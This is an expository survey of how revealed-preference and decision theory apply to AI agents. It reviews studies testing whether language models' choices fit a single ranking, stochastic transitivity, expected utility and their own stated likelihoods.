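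In general, some likelihood function fits the valuations if and only if no combination of the investments has a total value above its payoff in every state. Sales count as negative amounts, so selling both investments has a value of −0.8 and a payoff of −1, which shows that no single likelihood function fits the manager's valuations. If she may use maximin over a set of likelihoods, the critic may only use combinations with at most one negative amount, which excludes this one because it has two. She can then defend both valuations by saying that the chance of each state is between 0.4 and 0.6. With two states, any inconsistency shows up in some pair of valuations, but with more states the observer may have to check larger sets of valuations.

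Gilboa and Samuelson accept any beliefs that fit the manager's decisions, however implausible, so passing their test doesn't show that she held those beliefs when she decided. Even if neither likelihoods nor utilities are known, some choices can still be inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Gilboa and Samuelson cite a 2015 result by Echenique and Saito that characterises the consistent choices when the outcomes are amounts of money.

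There is a third unknown, which is how well the agent pursues what it wants. AI researchers often use the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, in which the probability of choosing option f is proportional to

exp(β·EU(f))

When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best option. Only the product of β and the utilities affects its choices, so an agent with strong preferences that makes many mistakes chooses exactly like one with weak preferences that makes few. If β could be negative, the same choices could also come from an agent with the opposite utilities that consistently chooses what it likes least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out such hypotheses about people. Observers exclude them by assuming that the agent is at least roughly competent.

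### When the agent has to answer

Noise causes another problem if the agent's ranking has gaps. When developers tune a language model to human preferences, they commonly show a person two of its answers and ask which is better. She has to pick one, even if she can't compare them. If she sees the same two answers again later, she may pick the other, and her choices will then contradict each other if they are read as preferences. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will look like someone who makes mistakes, although she has made none.

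The same thing can happen when a researcher tests an AI agent and requires an answer to every question. Suppose an assistant acts only on what u1 and u2 agree on, where u1 gives the plane, train and coach 10, 4 and 0, and u2 gives them 0, 4 and 10. If it has to choose between the plane and the coach, it might pick each half the time. So would a noisy maximiser that values all three tickets equally, and so would an agent that acts on u1 or u2 at random each time. More repetitions of this one choice won't separate them, but other choices will:

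| Choice | Boltzmann chooser that values the tickets equally | Agent that draws u1 or u2 each time | Agent with a preferential gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane or coach, repeatedly | Each half the time | Each half the time | May vary, or always be the same |
| Coach with or without free coffee | Coffee more than half the time | Always coffee | Always coffee |
| Coach with coffee, or plane | Coach as often as coffee won in the previous row | Each half the time | May choose either |
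| The same, or let a coin decide | Sometimes the coin | Never the coin | May choose the coin |
| Plane, train or coach | Each a third of the time | Never the train | Never the train, under E-admissibility |

The coffee is the most useful test for noise. In the Boltzmann model, the effect of a small improvement depends only on how much utility it adds. If coffee decides between two coach tickets 90% of the time, it must also decide between the coach and the plane 90% of the time. For an agent with a gap, the coffee can settle the first choice without affecting the second.

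Adding a ticket to the menu is another way to detect noise. A Boltzmann chooser that picks the train as often as the plane still does so when the coach is added. After this addition, an agent with a gap will stop picking the train if it follows E-admissibility, but not necessarily if it follows maximality, so seeing it still pick the train doesn't rule out a gap.

Neither test distinguishes a gap from a taste that changes at random, since both can produce the same pattern. To help tell them apart, the observer can let the agent decline to choose and leave the decision to a coin. An agent that has drawn u1 won't do this, because it strictly prefers the plane at that moment. If an agent often leaves the choice to a coin, even when one ticket comes with coffee, this is evidence of a gap. If it never does, the observer learns little, because an agent with a gap is free to choose either ticket.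 Asking the user to decide isn't evidence of a gap, because even an agent with a complete ranking may prefer to do that, as in the off-switch game.

An agent with a gap may also choose the same way every time, for example by taking whichever ticket is listed first. It then seems to have a firm preference until the observer changes the order.

### What repeated choices can show

Transitivity is defined for definite preferences, so it can't be applied directly to an agent that sometimes gives different answers to the same question. P(A≻B) is the probability that the agent picks A when it must choose between A and B. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tests language models against two probabilistic versions of transitivity.

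The first is weak stochastic transitivity. If P(A≻B) and P(B≻C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A≻C) must be at least 1/2. This holds for every three options if and only if some utility function gives A at least as much utility as B exactly when the agent picks A over B at least half the time. The condition does not limit how often the agent departs from its majority choice.

A stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires P(A≻C) to be at least as large as both of the other two probabilities. Boltzmann choosers satisfy it because their odds multiply. If such an agent picks the plane over the train two thirds of the time, and the train over the coach two thirds of the time, the odds are 2 to 1 in each case. It then picks the plane over the coach with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

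The other model that Song and colleagues use is the random-ranking model. Here the agent draws a complete ranking from a fixed distribution each time it chooses, then follows it. P(A≻B) is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. For any three options, these probabilities must satisfy

P(A≻B) + P(B≻C) − P(A≻C) ≤ 1

To see why, take a single ranking and score each of the three statements 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C, so the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise, at most one of the first two statements is true, so the left side is at most 1. An average over rankings can't exceed 1 either. For up to five options, an agent's choice probabilities fit the model if and only if this inequality holds for every three options. With six or more, further conditions are needed.

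Suppose the assistant draws one of the three Condorcet rankings, each with probability 1/3. It picks the plane over the train with probability 2/3, the train over the coach with probability 2/3, and the plane over the coach with probability 1/3. The left side of the inequality is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so the choices fit the random-ranking model, as they must. But they violate weak stochastic transitivity, because the assistant picks the plane over the coach less than half the time.

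Choices can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity when no distribution over rankings could produce them. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the majorities form a ranking, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the maximum of 1 for any distribution over rankings.

A cycle in the majorities therefore doesn't show that any one choice came from a circular preference. The observer may have combined choices made for different reasons, such as bookings for three users with different tastes. If the observer can sort the bookings by user, each user's bookings may fit one ranking perfectly. If nothing explains why the ranking switches, the assistant lacks action coherence even though it passes the random-ranking test, because its utility function changes without any new evidence.

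An agent can also pass the tests without responding to the options at all. One that tosses a coin every time chooses each option in a pair with probability 1/2, which satisfies all three conditions. So does a model that always picks the first option listed, if the observer shows each pair equally often in both orders and pools the results, as Song and colleagues do. An observer who also keeps separate counts for each order can see whether the agent is responding to the options or to their position.

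A random record is also less likely to pass weak stochastic transitivity when there are more options. If chance decided the majority choice in each pair, six of the eight possible patterns for three options would contain no cycles, so a random record would pass 75% of the time. Five options give ten pairs and 1,024 patterns, of which only 120 match a ranking, so a random record would pass about 12% of the time.

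Since the observer sees only a limited number of choices, the true probabilities are uncertain. Song and colleagues therefore compare each transitive model with one that allows any probabilities. They calculate a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed choices under the transitive model divided by their probability under the unrestricted one. They take a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

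### A misread menu

All these tests assume that the agent understood its options as the observer did. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) drops this assumption. In its example, someone asks an AI for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization. The AI interprets "economics" more broadly than the person does and recommends a paper from a political science journal.

In the model, the AI replaces the menu S with its own interpretation I(S), then picks the option it most prefers from I(S). The interpretation may omit options that are on the menu or include options that aren't. The only requirement is monotonicity, which means adding options to the real menu never removes any from the interpreted one.

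This changes what counts as evidence of a preference. Normally, if an agent picks the plane when the train is also on sale, an observer can infer that it prefers the plane. Here the AI might not have considered the train, so the observer also needs to see it pick the train from a smaller menu contained in the first. By monotonicity, the AI's interpretation of the larger menu then included the train too, and the AI still picked the plane. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of recommendations fits their model if and only if the preferences revealed in this way never form a cycle.

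Suppose the assistant reads "coach" as an economy seat on the plane, as an American might, and prefers the plane to the train. It recommends the plane from every menu that includes either the plane or the coach, and the train only when nothing else is on sale. These recommendations fit the model, but they don't show where the assistant ranks a real coach, because it never considers one. To a user who ranks the plane first, the train second and the coach third, the recommendations seem right as long as the plane is on sale. Kops and Tsakas conclude more generally that an AI's recommendations can all match a person's preferences even though its own preferences are different.

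When an AI's recommendations pass the test, the theorem shows that misreading menus would be enough to explain its mistakes. An AI might make the same mistakes for some other reason and still pass, so the theorem doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that misreading is the only cause and that more training in interpretation could therefore fix them.

To identify the preferences fully, Kops and Tsakas add a stronger requirement called double monotonicity. One menu's interpretation may be contained in another's only if the first menu is contained in the second. An observer can then learn how the AI interprets each option by offering it alone. The assistant above fails this requirement because it recommends the plane both when only the plane is on sale and when only the coach is.

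Even this doesn't guarantee that the AI reads anything correctly. Suppose another assistant ranks the plane above the train and the train above the coach, but reads "plane" as train, "train" as coach and "coach" as plane. Offered the plane and the train, it thinks it is choosing between the train and the coach, and recommends the train. An observer who saw only this choice would wrongly conclude that it prefers the train to the plane. The observer could detect the error when the assistant is offered the train and the coach, because it then recommends the plane, which isn't one of the options.

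If an AI also correctly identifies which options are available, the test is whether its choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom requires that if the AI ever picks A when B is available, it never picks B when A is available.

In the model, an observer can detect a misreading because the AI names the option it has in mind. A real assistant might instead answer with the word on the menu. If it misreads "coach" as an economy seat and replies "coach", its answer is always on the menu and its choices can satisfy every axiom. An observer who compares only the words will find a consistent ranking, but it will be a ranking of what the assistant thinks the words mean. To check for a misreading, the observer needs evidence beyond the choices, such as the assistant's description of the journey it is about to book.

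## Do language models choose as if they had one ranking?

Large language models' choices often nearly fit one ranking but rarely fit it exactly. On moral questions, a model's ranking may change when the same options appear in a different order. A model could depart from one ranking because it makes random errors, because it switches between several rankings, or because it has a preferential gap and picks an answer only because it has to give one. Most studies so far don't let us distinguish all three explanations.

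### One noisy scale

*Utility Engineering* argues that language models choose as if they had a single ranking. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models, asked which outcome each model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and counted how often the model chose each one. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program selected the pairs likely to be most informative.

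They then fitted a model of choice named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In a Thurstonian model, an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next. Each time, the agent draws a utility for each outcome from a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², then picks the outcome with the higher draw. If the draws are independent, the probability of picking A over B is

P(A≻B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

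where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the agent picks the better outcome Φ(1) = 84% of the time. The outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time, so the averages form a ranking and the choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

Larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better. These models chose more decisively, which the researchers treated as a sign of completeness. But a model could choose decisively within each pair and still have no consistent ranking, so the researchers also sampled sets of three outcomes and measured how often the choices formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles were less common in models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They occurred less than 1% of the time in the largest models,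 compared with 25% for an agent that chooses by coin toss.

The low rate is good evidence that the choices follow some order, but that order could come from more than one ranking. Suppose a model draws one of two rankings at random for each choice. Its choices among three outcomes can form a circle only if the rankings disagree about at least two of the three pairs, and even then they do so at most a quarter of the time. If the rankings disagree about 2% of all pairs, at most 3% of triples contain two or more disagreements, so circles appear at most 0.75% of the time. With 500 outcomes, 2% is about 2,500 pairs, so a model could switch between two rankings that disagree about that many pairs and still rarely choose in a circle.

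The method can't detect a preferential gap either. If a model always answers "A" when it has no preference, each outcome wins half the time once the researchers pool the two orders. The fitted utilities then make the model look indifferent.

A good fit also doesn't show that a model maximises expected utility. The distances on the fitted scale come from how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, and they may not match the strengths of preference that its choices between lotteries would reveal. *Utility Engineering* therefore treats maximising expected utility as a separate requirement. A failed test would be hard to interpret, because a model could maximise expected utility but make errors that distort the fitted distances.

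### A test of the single ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenge the idea that these inconsistencies are just noise around one ranking. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks:

- which of two jokes is funnier;
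- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice;
- which of two US cities has the larger population; and
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

The researchers presented each of the 1,225 pairs in a task in both orders, using four versions of the prompt, and sampled several answers to each resulting prompt. They then sorted the items by overall win rate and measured how far each triple fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 90% of the time. If it does so only 70% of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

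Some shortfall will appear by chance in any limited sample. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated 1,000 sets of answers from an agent whose choice probabilities depend only on the gap between two items' win rates. They fitted this relationship to each model's choices, requiring only that a larger gap never lowers the probability of picking the item with the higher win rate. They used win rates to approximate utilities, which works best when the utilities are close together.

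The observed shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly every combination of model and task. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Different prompts might have produced different rankings, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each combination of prompt and order. The excess shortfall remained statistically significant throughout, but it was often small. Across the 27 combinations of model and task they list, the median excess ranged from 0.02 to 9.2 percentage points and was below 5 points in 19. A single ranking may therefore not describe the choices exactly but may still predict most of them well.

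The labels on the options could also have contributed. The researchers labelled the items with random letters instead of always using A and B. But according to their published procedure, they drew the two letters once for each pair and kept them for all of that pair's questions. A model that favours certain letters would then lean the same way every time it saw the pair. Repeating the questions or fixing the prompt and order would not remove this effect. The researchers didn't repeat the test with the same labels for every pair.

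#### Which models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity?

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true under their definition, in which every item's noise is drawn independently from the same distribution. The probability of picking one item over another then depends only on the gap between their average utilities, and if A ranks above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the largest of the three.

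The claim fails if some items are noisier than others. Suppose an agent's average utilities are 2 for the plane, 1 for the train and 0 for the coach. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the plane and the train but 3 for the coach, perhaps because coach journeys vary more. Under the Thurstonian formula, the agent picks the plane over the train 92% of the time, the train over the coach 63% of the time, and the plane over the coach only 74% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the agent has one ranking of average utilities.

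An agent that draws from the three Condorcet rankings at random violates the condition too.

*Utility Engineering* gives every outcome its own variance, although Chawla and colleagues cite its model as one that assumes identically distributed noise. Their test can therefore reject a ranking that this model allows. Circles in the majority choices are stronger evidence against a single ranking, because a Thurstonian model with independent draws can't produce them, whatever the variances. If the pattern in GPT-OSS 20B's choices isn't due to sampling error or the labels, it counts against both kinds of single-ranking model.

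### Do several rankings fit better?

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model contains several orderings, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". For each choice, such an agent draws one ordering with a fixed probability, then either tosses a coin or makes a noisy choice based on that ordering's scores. They allowed up to five orderings and calculated the effective number of orderings for each fit. This number is 1 if one ordering has all the weight, about 1.4 if two split it 90/10, and 2 if two share it equally.

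The effective number of orderings ranged from 1.00 to 4.89. It was 1.00 in 8 of the 28 fits, including those for three of the four tasks with each of Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B. Four other fits failed the researchers' checks that the calculation had settled on a reliable answer. The method became less accurate with five orderings when they tested it on artificial data, so the values near 5 are also uncertain.

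The eight fits with one ordering weaken the link between the two parts of the paper. In all eight cases, the earlier test had still shown more violations of strong stochastic transitivity than noise should produce. For Gemma 3 12B on half-lives, the median excess was 4.1 percentage points. The violations in these cases must come from something other than a second ordering, such as unequal noise or effects specific to certain pairs.

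On the runaway-car task, the orderings sometimes look like different moral views. For human answers to the same dilemmas, the fit gave 59% of the weight to an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, and 26% to one that protects doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering that resembled the first. Gemma 3 12B had two main orderings that fitted neither description.

The city task shows a different kind of uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main ordering. Denver is 19th. The question has a correct answer, so these orderings don't represent different preferences. They seem to vary because the model is uncertain about a fact. A model with consistent preferences could also give varying answers when it has little information about the outcomes it compares.

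To test whether the extra orderings helped, the researchers fitted them to four fifths of the pairs and predicted the choices in the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had left out every pair once. In most cases, several orderings predicted the choices at least as well as one. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for cities and jokes. The researchers chart the results for each case but give no overall number.

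The single-ordering models in this comparison, including one with added coin tosses, assume that every item is equally noisy. *Utility Engineering* gives each item its own variance, but none of these models does. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether several orderings predict better than one ordering with unequal noise.

### Choices between gambles

Song and colleagues tested both weak stochastic transitivity and the random-ranking model on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Six were base and chat versions of Llama 2, and four were base and instruct versions of Llama 3. Base models are trained only to continue text. The models chose between gambles from five sets of five, taken from experiments on people. One gamble offers a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00, and another an 8/24 chance of winning 4.75. The researchers wrote each question in six formats and asked it in both orders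 with ten random seeds, which gave 60,000 choices.

The study calculated 600 Bayes factors, one for each combination of Llama version, gamble set, format and transitivity condition. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the random-ranking model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the question gave probabilities as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, so presenting the same gamble differently could affect the result.

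The random-ranking model had the most support in most cases, and consistently for the base models. But an agent that tossed a coin for every choice would produce the same result. Choice probabilities of one half lie well inside the range that the random-ranking model allows, but on the boundary of the range for weak stochastic transitivity, where a small sampling error can make choices appear circular. With five options, the random-ranking model also allows only 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities, compared with 12% for weak stochastic transitivity, so it gains more support when the data fall inside its range.

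Pooling the two orders also hides any tendency to choose whichever gamble comes first. So although Song and colleagues found few clear violations of transitivity, their results don't establish that the base models had any preferences between the gambles. A preferential gap that led to evenly split answers would also produce few clear violations.

### Choices between moral principles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by keeping the two orders separate and reading choice probabilities directly from the models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers asked which of two situations was morally worse and told the model to answer "1" or "2". The probabilities of those two tokens gave the choice probability without sampling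 error.

The situations described violations of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for others' physical well-being. In one, a boy throws rocks at cows. In another, a former US general says he would never buy an American product. Each set of seven violations produced 21 choices. With six levels of severity and two orders, each of the five language models completed 12 sets. The table shows how many of these sets fitted each description:

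| Language model | One ranking, followed at least half the time | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | Random-ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (out of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Of the 60 sets, 36 (60%) fitted one ranking, though most of these rankings were weak. If chance had decided the majority choice in every pair, only 0.24% of sets would have fitted one.

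Switching between rankings doesn't explain those 24 failures, because all 13 sets that fitted the random-ranking model also fitted a single ranking. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose is a special case of that model, since randomly drawn rankings could produce both its noisy choices and its coin tosses. It therefore can't exactly fit the other 47 sets, however many orderings it includes. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* can't either, because each draw of its utilities also produces a ranking.

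However, a set fails this test whether it misses by a little or a lot. If a language model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.99, it must pick A over C with probability at least 0.98 to fit the random-ranking model. At 0.97 it fails, although a mixture of rankings would come very close. The results show that an exact description fails, but they don't measure how accurately an approximate one would predict the choices.

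#### The effect of order

Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations where no ranking fitted, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In 8 of the 30, it changed whether any ranking fitted. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result in both orders at three of the six severity levels.

Some of the rankings may have come largely from the order in which the situations appeared. At the fifth level of severity, Gemini ranked physical care as the worst violation, followed by sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority and loyalty. When the researchers reversed the order of the situations, it produced almost exactly the opposite ranking, with only emotional care and liberty out of place. If the questions listed the principles in a consistent sequence, a model that always chose the first situation could produce this pattern and appear to have a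 clear ranking each time.

Averaging hides this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the results for four of the five models fitted both one ranking and the random-ranking model. Gemini was one of the four, though none of its individual sets had fitted the random-ranking model. Averaging a ranking with its reverse gives probabilities of one half, which are easy to fit. But if every individual set fits the random-ranking model, their average must fit it too.

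All four averaged rankings put physical care first and loyalty last. Wasson and colleagues consider this agreement an artefact and write that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones. But in their detailed results, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth level of severity, in both orders.

Averaging may also reveal a weak preference by cancelling out the effect of position, but that preference needn't be about moral principles. The researchers grouped the situations using scores from human raters, who found the physical-care violation more serious than the loyalty violation at every level. The language models may just have picked the more serious act.

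### Choices between investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found more consistent choices in a simpler task. They asked twelve models to choose between investments described by two numbers, the expected return and the standard deviation, a measure of risk. One option might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. Each model answered with a single token.

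Before choosing a token, a language model gives each one a score. It then picks one according to the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, with the scores as utilities and β equal to 1/τ, where τ is a setting called temperature. Buchanan and Foster show that adding random noise to every score and picking the highest gives the same probabilities. This is true of any scores, so a model's answers to a single question always fit some noisy utility function. Whether the model has stable preferences depends on how its scores change from one question to another.

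They therefore tested the models across many questions. The models almost always rejected an investment with a lower return and more risk than the alternative, ranked the investments consistently, and responded smoothly to small changes in return and risk. They did worse on two tests of irrelevant features. Moving an investment to a different position could change its score, and so could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others. Under a Boltzmann model with fixed utilities, neither change would affect the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't, and that this instability makes a visible difference only when the options are close.

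The consistent rankings are less surprising than they would be for moral dilemmas, because a model can rank any number of these investments by subtracting a multiple of the risk from the return. All twelve models were risk-averse, to degrees that varied between developers, and training could bring one open-weight model's risk aversion close to a chosen target. These estimates assume a particular utility function of return and risk. They don't test the independence axiom, because the options don't state the probabilities of separate outcomes.

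### Does reasoning help?

Most of these results come from models that had to answer immediately. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off because they needed token probabilities, which they couldn't read after a model had reasoned. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose more consistently when they write out their reasoning first. Its questions tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and each model's score was the share of its decisions that satisfied these axioms. Models that reasoned scored higher across several model families and sizes.

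The researchers examined one small model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. Given a choice between a certain payment and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded the certain payment. Its choices fitted a utility function proportional to money, with the stated probabilities weighted accurately. When the researchers told models to act out an emotion, or altered the models' internal calculations to produce one, the models complied slightly less with the axioms.

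A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a model has a more stable ranking of its own. Some of the questions state a goal, so a model can pass them by calculating which answer meets it. Questions about money have a similar weakness even without a stated goal, because calculating the average payout is an obvious way to answer them consistently. The scores also combine results from four axioms, and a low score could reflect errors, changing preferences or missing preferences.

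Chawla and colleagues found many inconsistencies in models that reason before answering. OLMo 3 7B Think had the largest median excess shortfall, 9.2 percentage points on the runaway-car task, and DeepSeek-R1 14B had the highest effective number of orderings on the same task. The researchers didn't compare these models with versions that had reasoning turned off, so reasoning might still have made their choices more consistent, but it clearly didn't produce one exact ranking.

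None of these studies tested the leading models of autumn 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Wasson and colleagues left out Anthropic's models because the company doesn't provide token probabilities. Buchanan and Foster got around this by asking proprietary models the same questions repeatedly and counting the answers.

### Looking for preferential gaps

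Preferential gaps are the hardest of the three explanations to test with these data because the studies mainly use forced choices. Chawla and colleagues report that language models often refuse to choose, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may say they are picking at random. This could be a sign of a gap, but the researchers discarded any answer that didn't name one of the two options. Their coin-toss setting is also the same for every pair within an ordering, so it can't show that a model has a preference about some pairs and none about others.

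Buchanan and Foster test for completeness, but they define it as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. An agent with a preferential gap could score perfectly by always naming an option. The models' decisiveness in *Utility Engineering* doesn't rule out gaps either, since an agent with a gap can choose the same option every time.

Tak and colleagues allowed "Indifferent" as an answer to some of their questions. In one, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. In its written reasoning, the model went back and forth, noted that it didn't know the interest rate, and answered "Indifferent". That answer alone doesn't show whether the model was indifferent or had a gap in its preferences. Adding a dollar to tomorrow's payment would have helped to distinguish the two.

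The written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. When the options were $20 and $30, the same model reasoned that it couldn't receive money and so should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

The investment task could provide a better test, with a slightly higher return in place of the free coffee. Researchers could raise one investment's return by a tenth of a percentage point, then check whether the model consistently chooses the improved investment over the original but is barely more likely to choose it over a very different one. To rule out the possibility that the model switches between several attitudes to risk, they would also need to let it decide the second choice by coin flip.

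## Do language models' choices fit the likelihoods they state?

A language model can rank outcomes consistently and still act on likelihoods other than the ones it reports. Suppose the booking assistant says there is a 10% chance of fog but books the train. With utilities of 1 for the plane, 0.75 for the train and 0 for the coach, it should book the plane whenever the chance of fog is below 25%. Booking the train would make sense if the assistant treated the chance of fog as 40%, or if it believed the 10% figure but gave the train a utility of 0.95. Because researchers can't separate likelihoods from utilities using choices alone, they have started asking models for their likelihoods and comparing the answers with the models' choices.

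It takes more than one booking to show that the assistant's choices conflict with the likelihoods it states, because some utility for the train will fit any single booking. But if the assistant books the train when it states a likelihood of 10% and the plane when it states 30%, no fixed utility for the train fits both bookings.

### The contracts task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) looked for a threshold of this kind in models' decisions about paid work. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for a Python programming task that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model stated how likely it was to succeed, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code had passed. All of this stayed in the conversation.

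The researchers drew tasks in equal proportions from a set that every model could solve and a set that none could. Always accepting and always declining therefore both had an expected profit of zero. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. Each model went through 512 sequences of contracts. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

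If the likelihood of success is p, accepting has an expected profit of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars. An agent that cares only about expected profit accepts when p is above 50%. An agent with another utility function may have a different threshold, which can depend on how much money it has made so far. Barkan and colleagues therefore grouped the decisions by running total. For each total, they found the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, then calculated the share of decisions it predicted correctly. This share averaged close to 1 for every model.

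They then used the thresholds to work out a utility function for money. Write p_T(w) for the threshold when the running total is w dollars. At that likelihood, the agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p_T(w)·u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T(w))·u(w − 1) = u(w)

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the other utilities one dollar at a time. For example, if the threshold at a total of zero is 60%, then 0.6·1 + 0.4·u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −1.5. Starting from zero, losing a dollar matters 1.5 times as much to this agent as gaining one. Every model was risk-averse at every total, though most were less risk-averse after losing more than $2.

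Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the likelihoods they stated. But the decisions were poor because the models were overconfident. After eight contracts, every model's average stated chance of success was still above 50%, although each could solve only half the tasks.

The evidence for rationality is weaker than it looks. A model that accepted 95% of contracts would score at least 95% on the threshold test even if it ignored its stated likelihoods, because a threshold of zero would predict all of its acceptances. The researchers also note that every fitted utility function rises with money, as a rational agent's should, but their calculation guarantees this. Rearranging the equation gives

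u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p_T(w))/p_T(w))·(u(w) − u(w − 1))

so each step is a positive multiple of the one before, whatever the thresholds are.

The risk aversion may have come from the instructions. The prompt set the goal of maximising profit, which implies accepting contracts with more than a 50% chance of success, but it also included an instruction to decline any contract the model wasn't confident about. After a failure, the instructions were to be more cautious. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth, while its stated chance of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. Claude may instead have learned from earlier failures in ways that affected its decisions but not its stated likelihoods.

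The biggest limitation is that the model gave its likelihood and then its decision in the same reply, so it could have based the decision on the number it had just written. A fit between the two therefore doesn't show that the same likelihood would guide the model's decision if nobody had asked for one.

### A test that needs no utility function

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) described patients to four models and asked for likelihoods and decisions in separate conversations. The models were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. One prompt asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. The other asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it couldn't decide, they counted the answer as a deferral. Otherwise, they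 counted it as a diagnosis that the condition was present or absent. They used 200 patients for each of four conditions (structural heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant colic) and repeated the questions five times.

Their method doesn't assume a particular utility function or require the agent to choose the best option every time. It covers any agent that sets its choice probabilities q to maximise

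Σ_a q_a·EU(a) − C(q)

Here q_a is the probability of taking action a, and C is a convex penalty that can make the agent spread its choices over several actions. One such penalty produces the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, and another penalises departures from a default policy. The utility of an action may depend on whether the patient is ill but not on other details of the case, since otherwise some utility function would fit any behaviour.

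If such an agent's stated probabilities are its real ones, its record must satisfy two conditions, which can be called sufficiency and responsiveness.

Sufficiency means that, once we know the stated probability, knowing the model's choice doesn't help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each of 200 patients, then diagnoses the condition in 100 of them and rules it out in the other 100. If 45 patients in the first group and 15 in the second are ill, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out, even though 30% is correct for the 200 patients as a whole. Sufficiency would hold if 30 patients in each group were ill.

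The agent must satisfy sufficiency because the details of a case affect its choice only through its belief. If it has the same belief about 200 patients, it chooses with the same probabilities for each, so its choices can't help to predict which ones are ill. By the same reasoning, no detail of a case should help to predict the choice once the belief is known. But Yamin and colleagues test only whether the choice predicts the illness, so a model whose choices varied with an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's name, could still pass.

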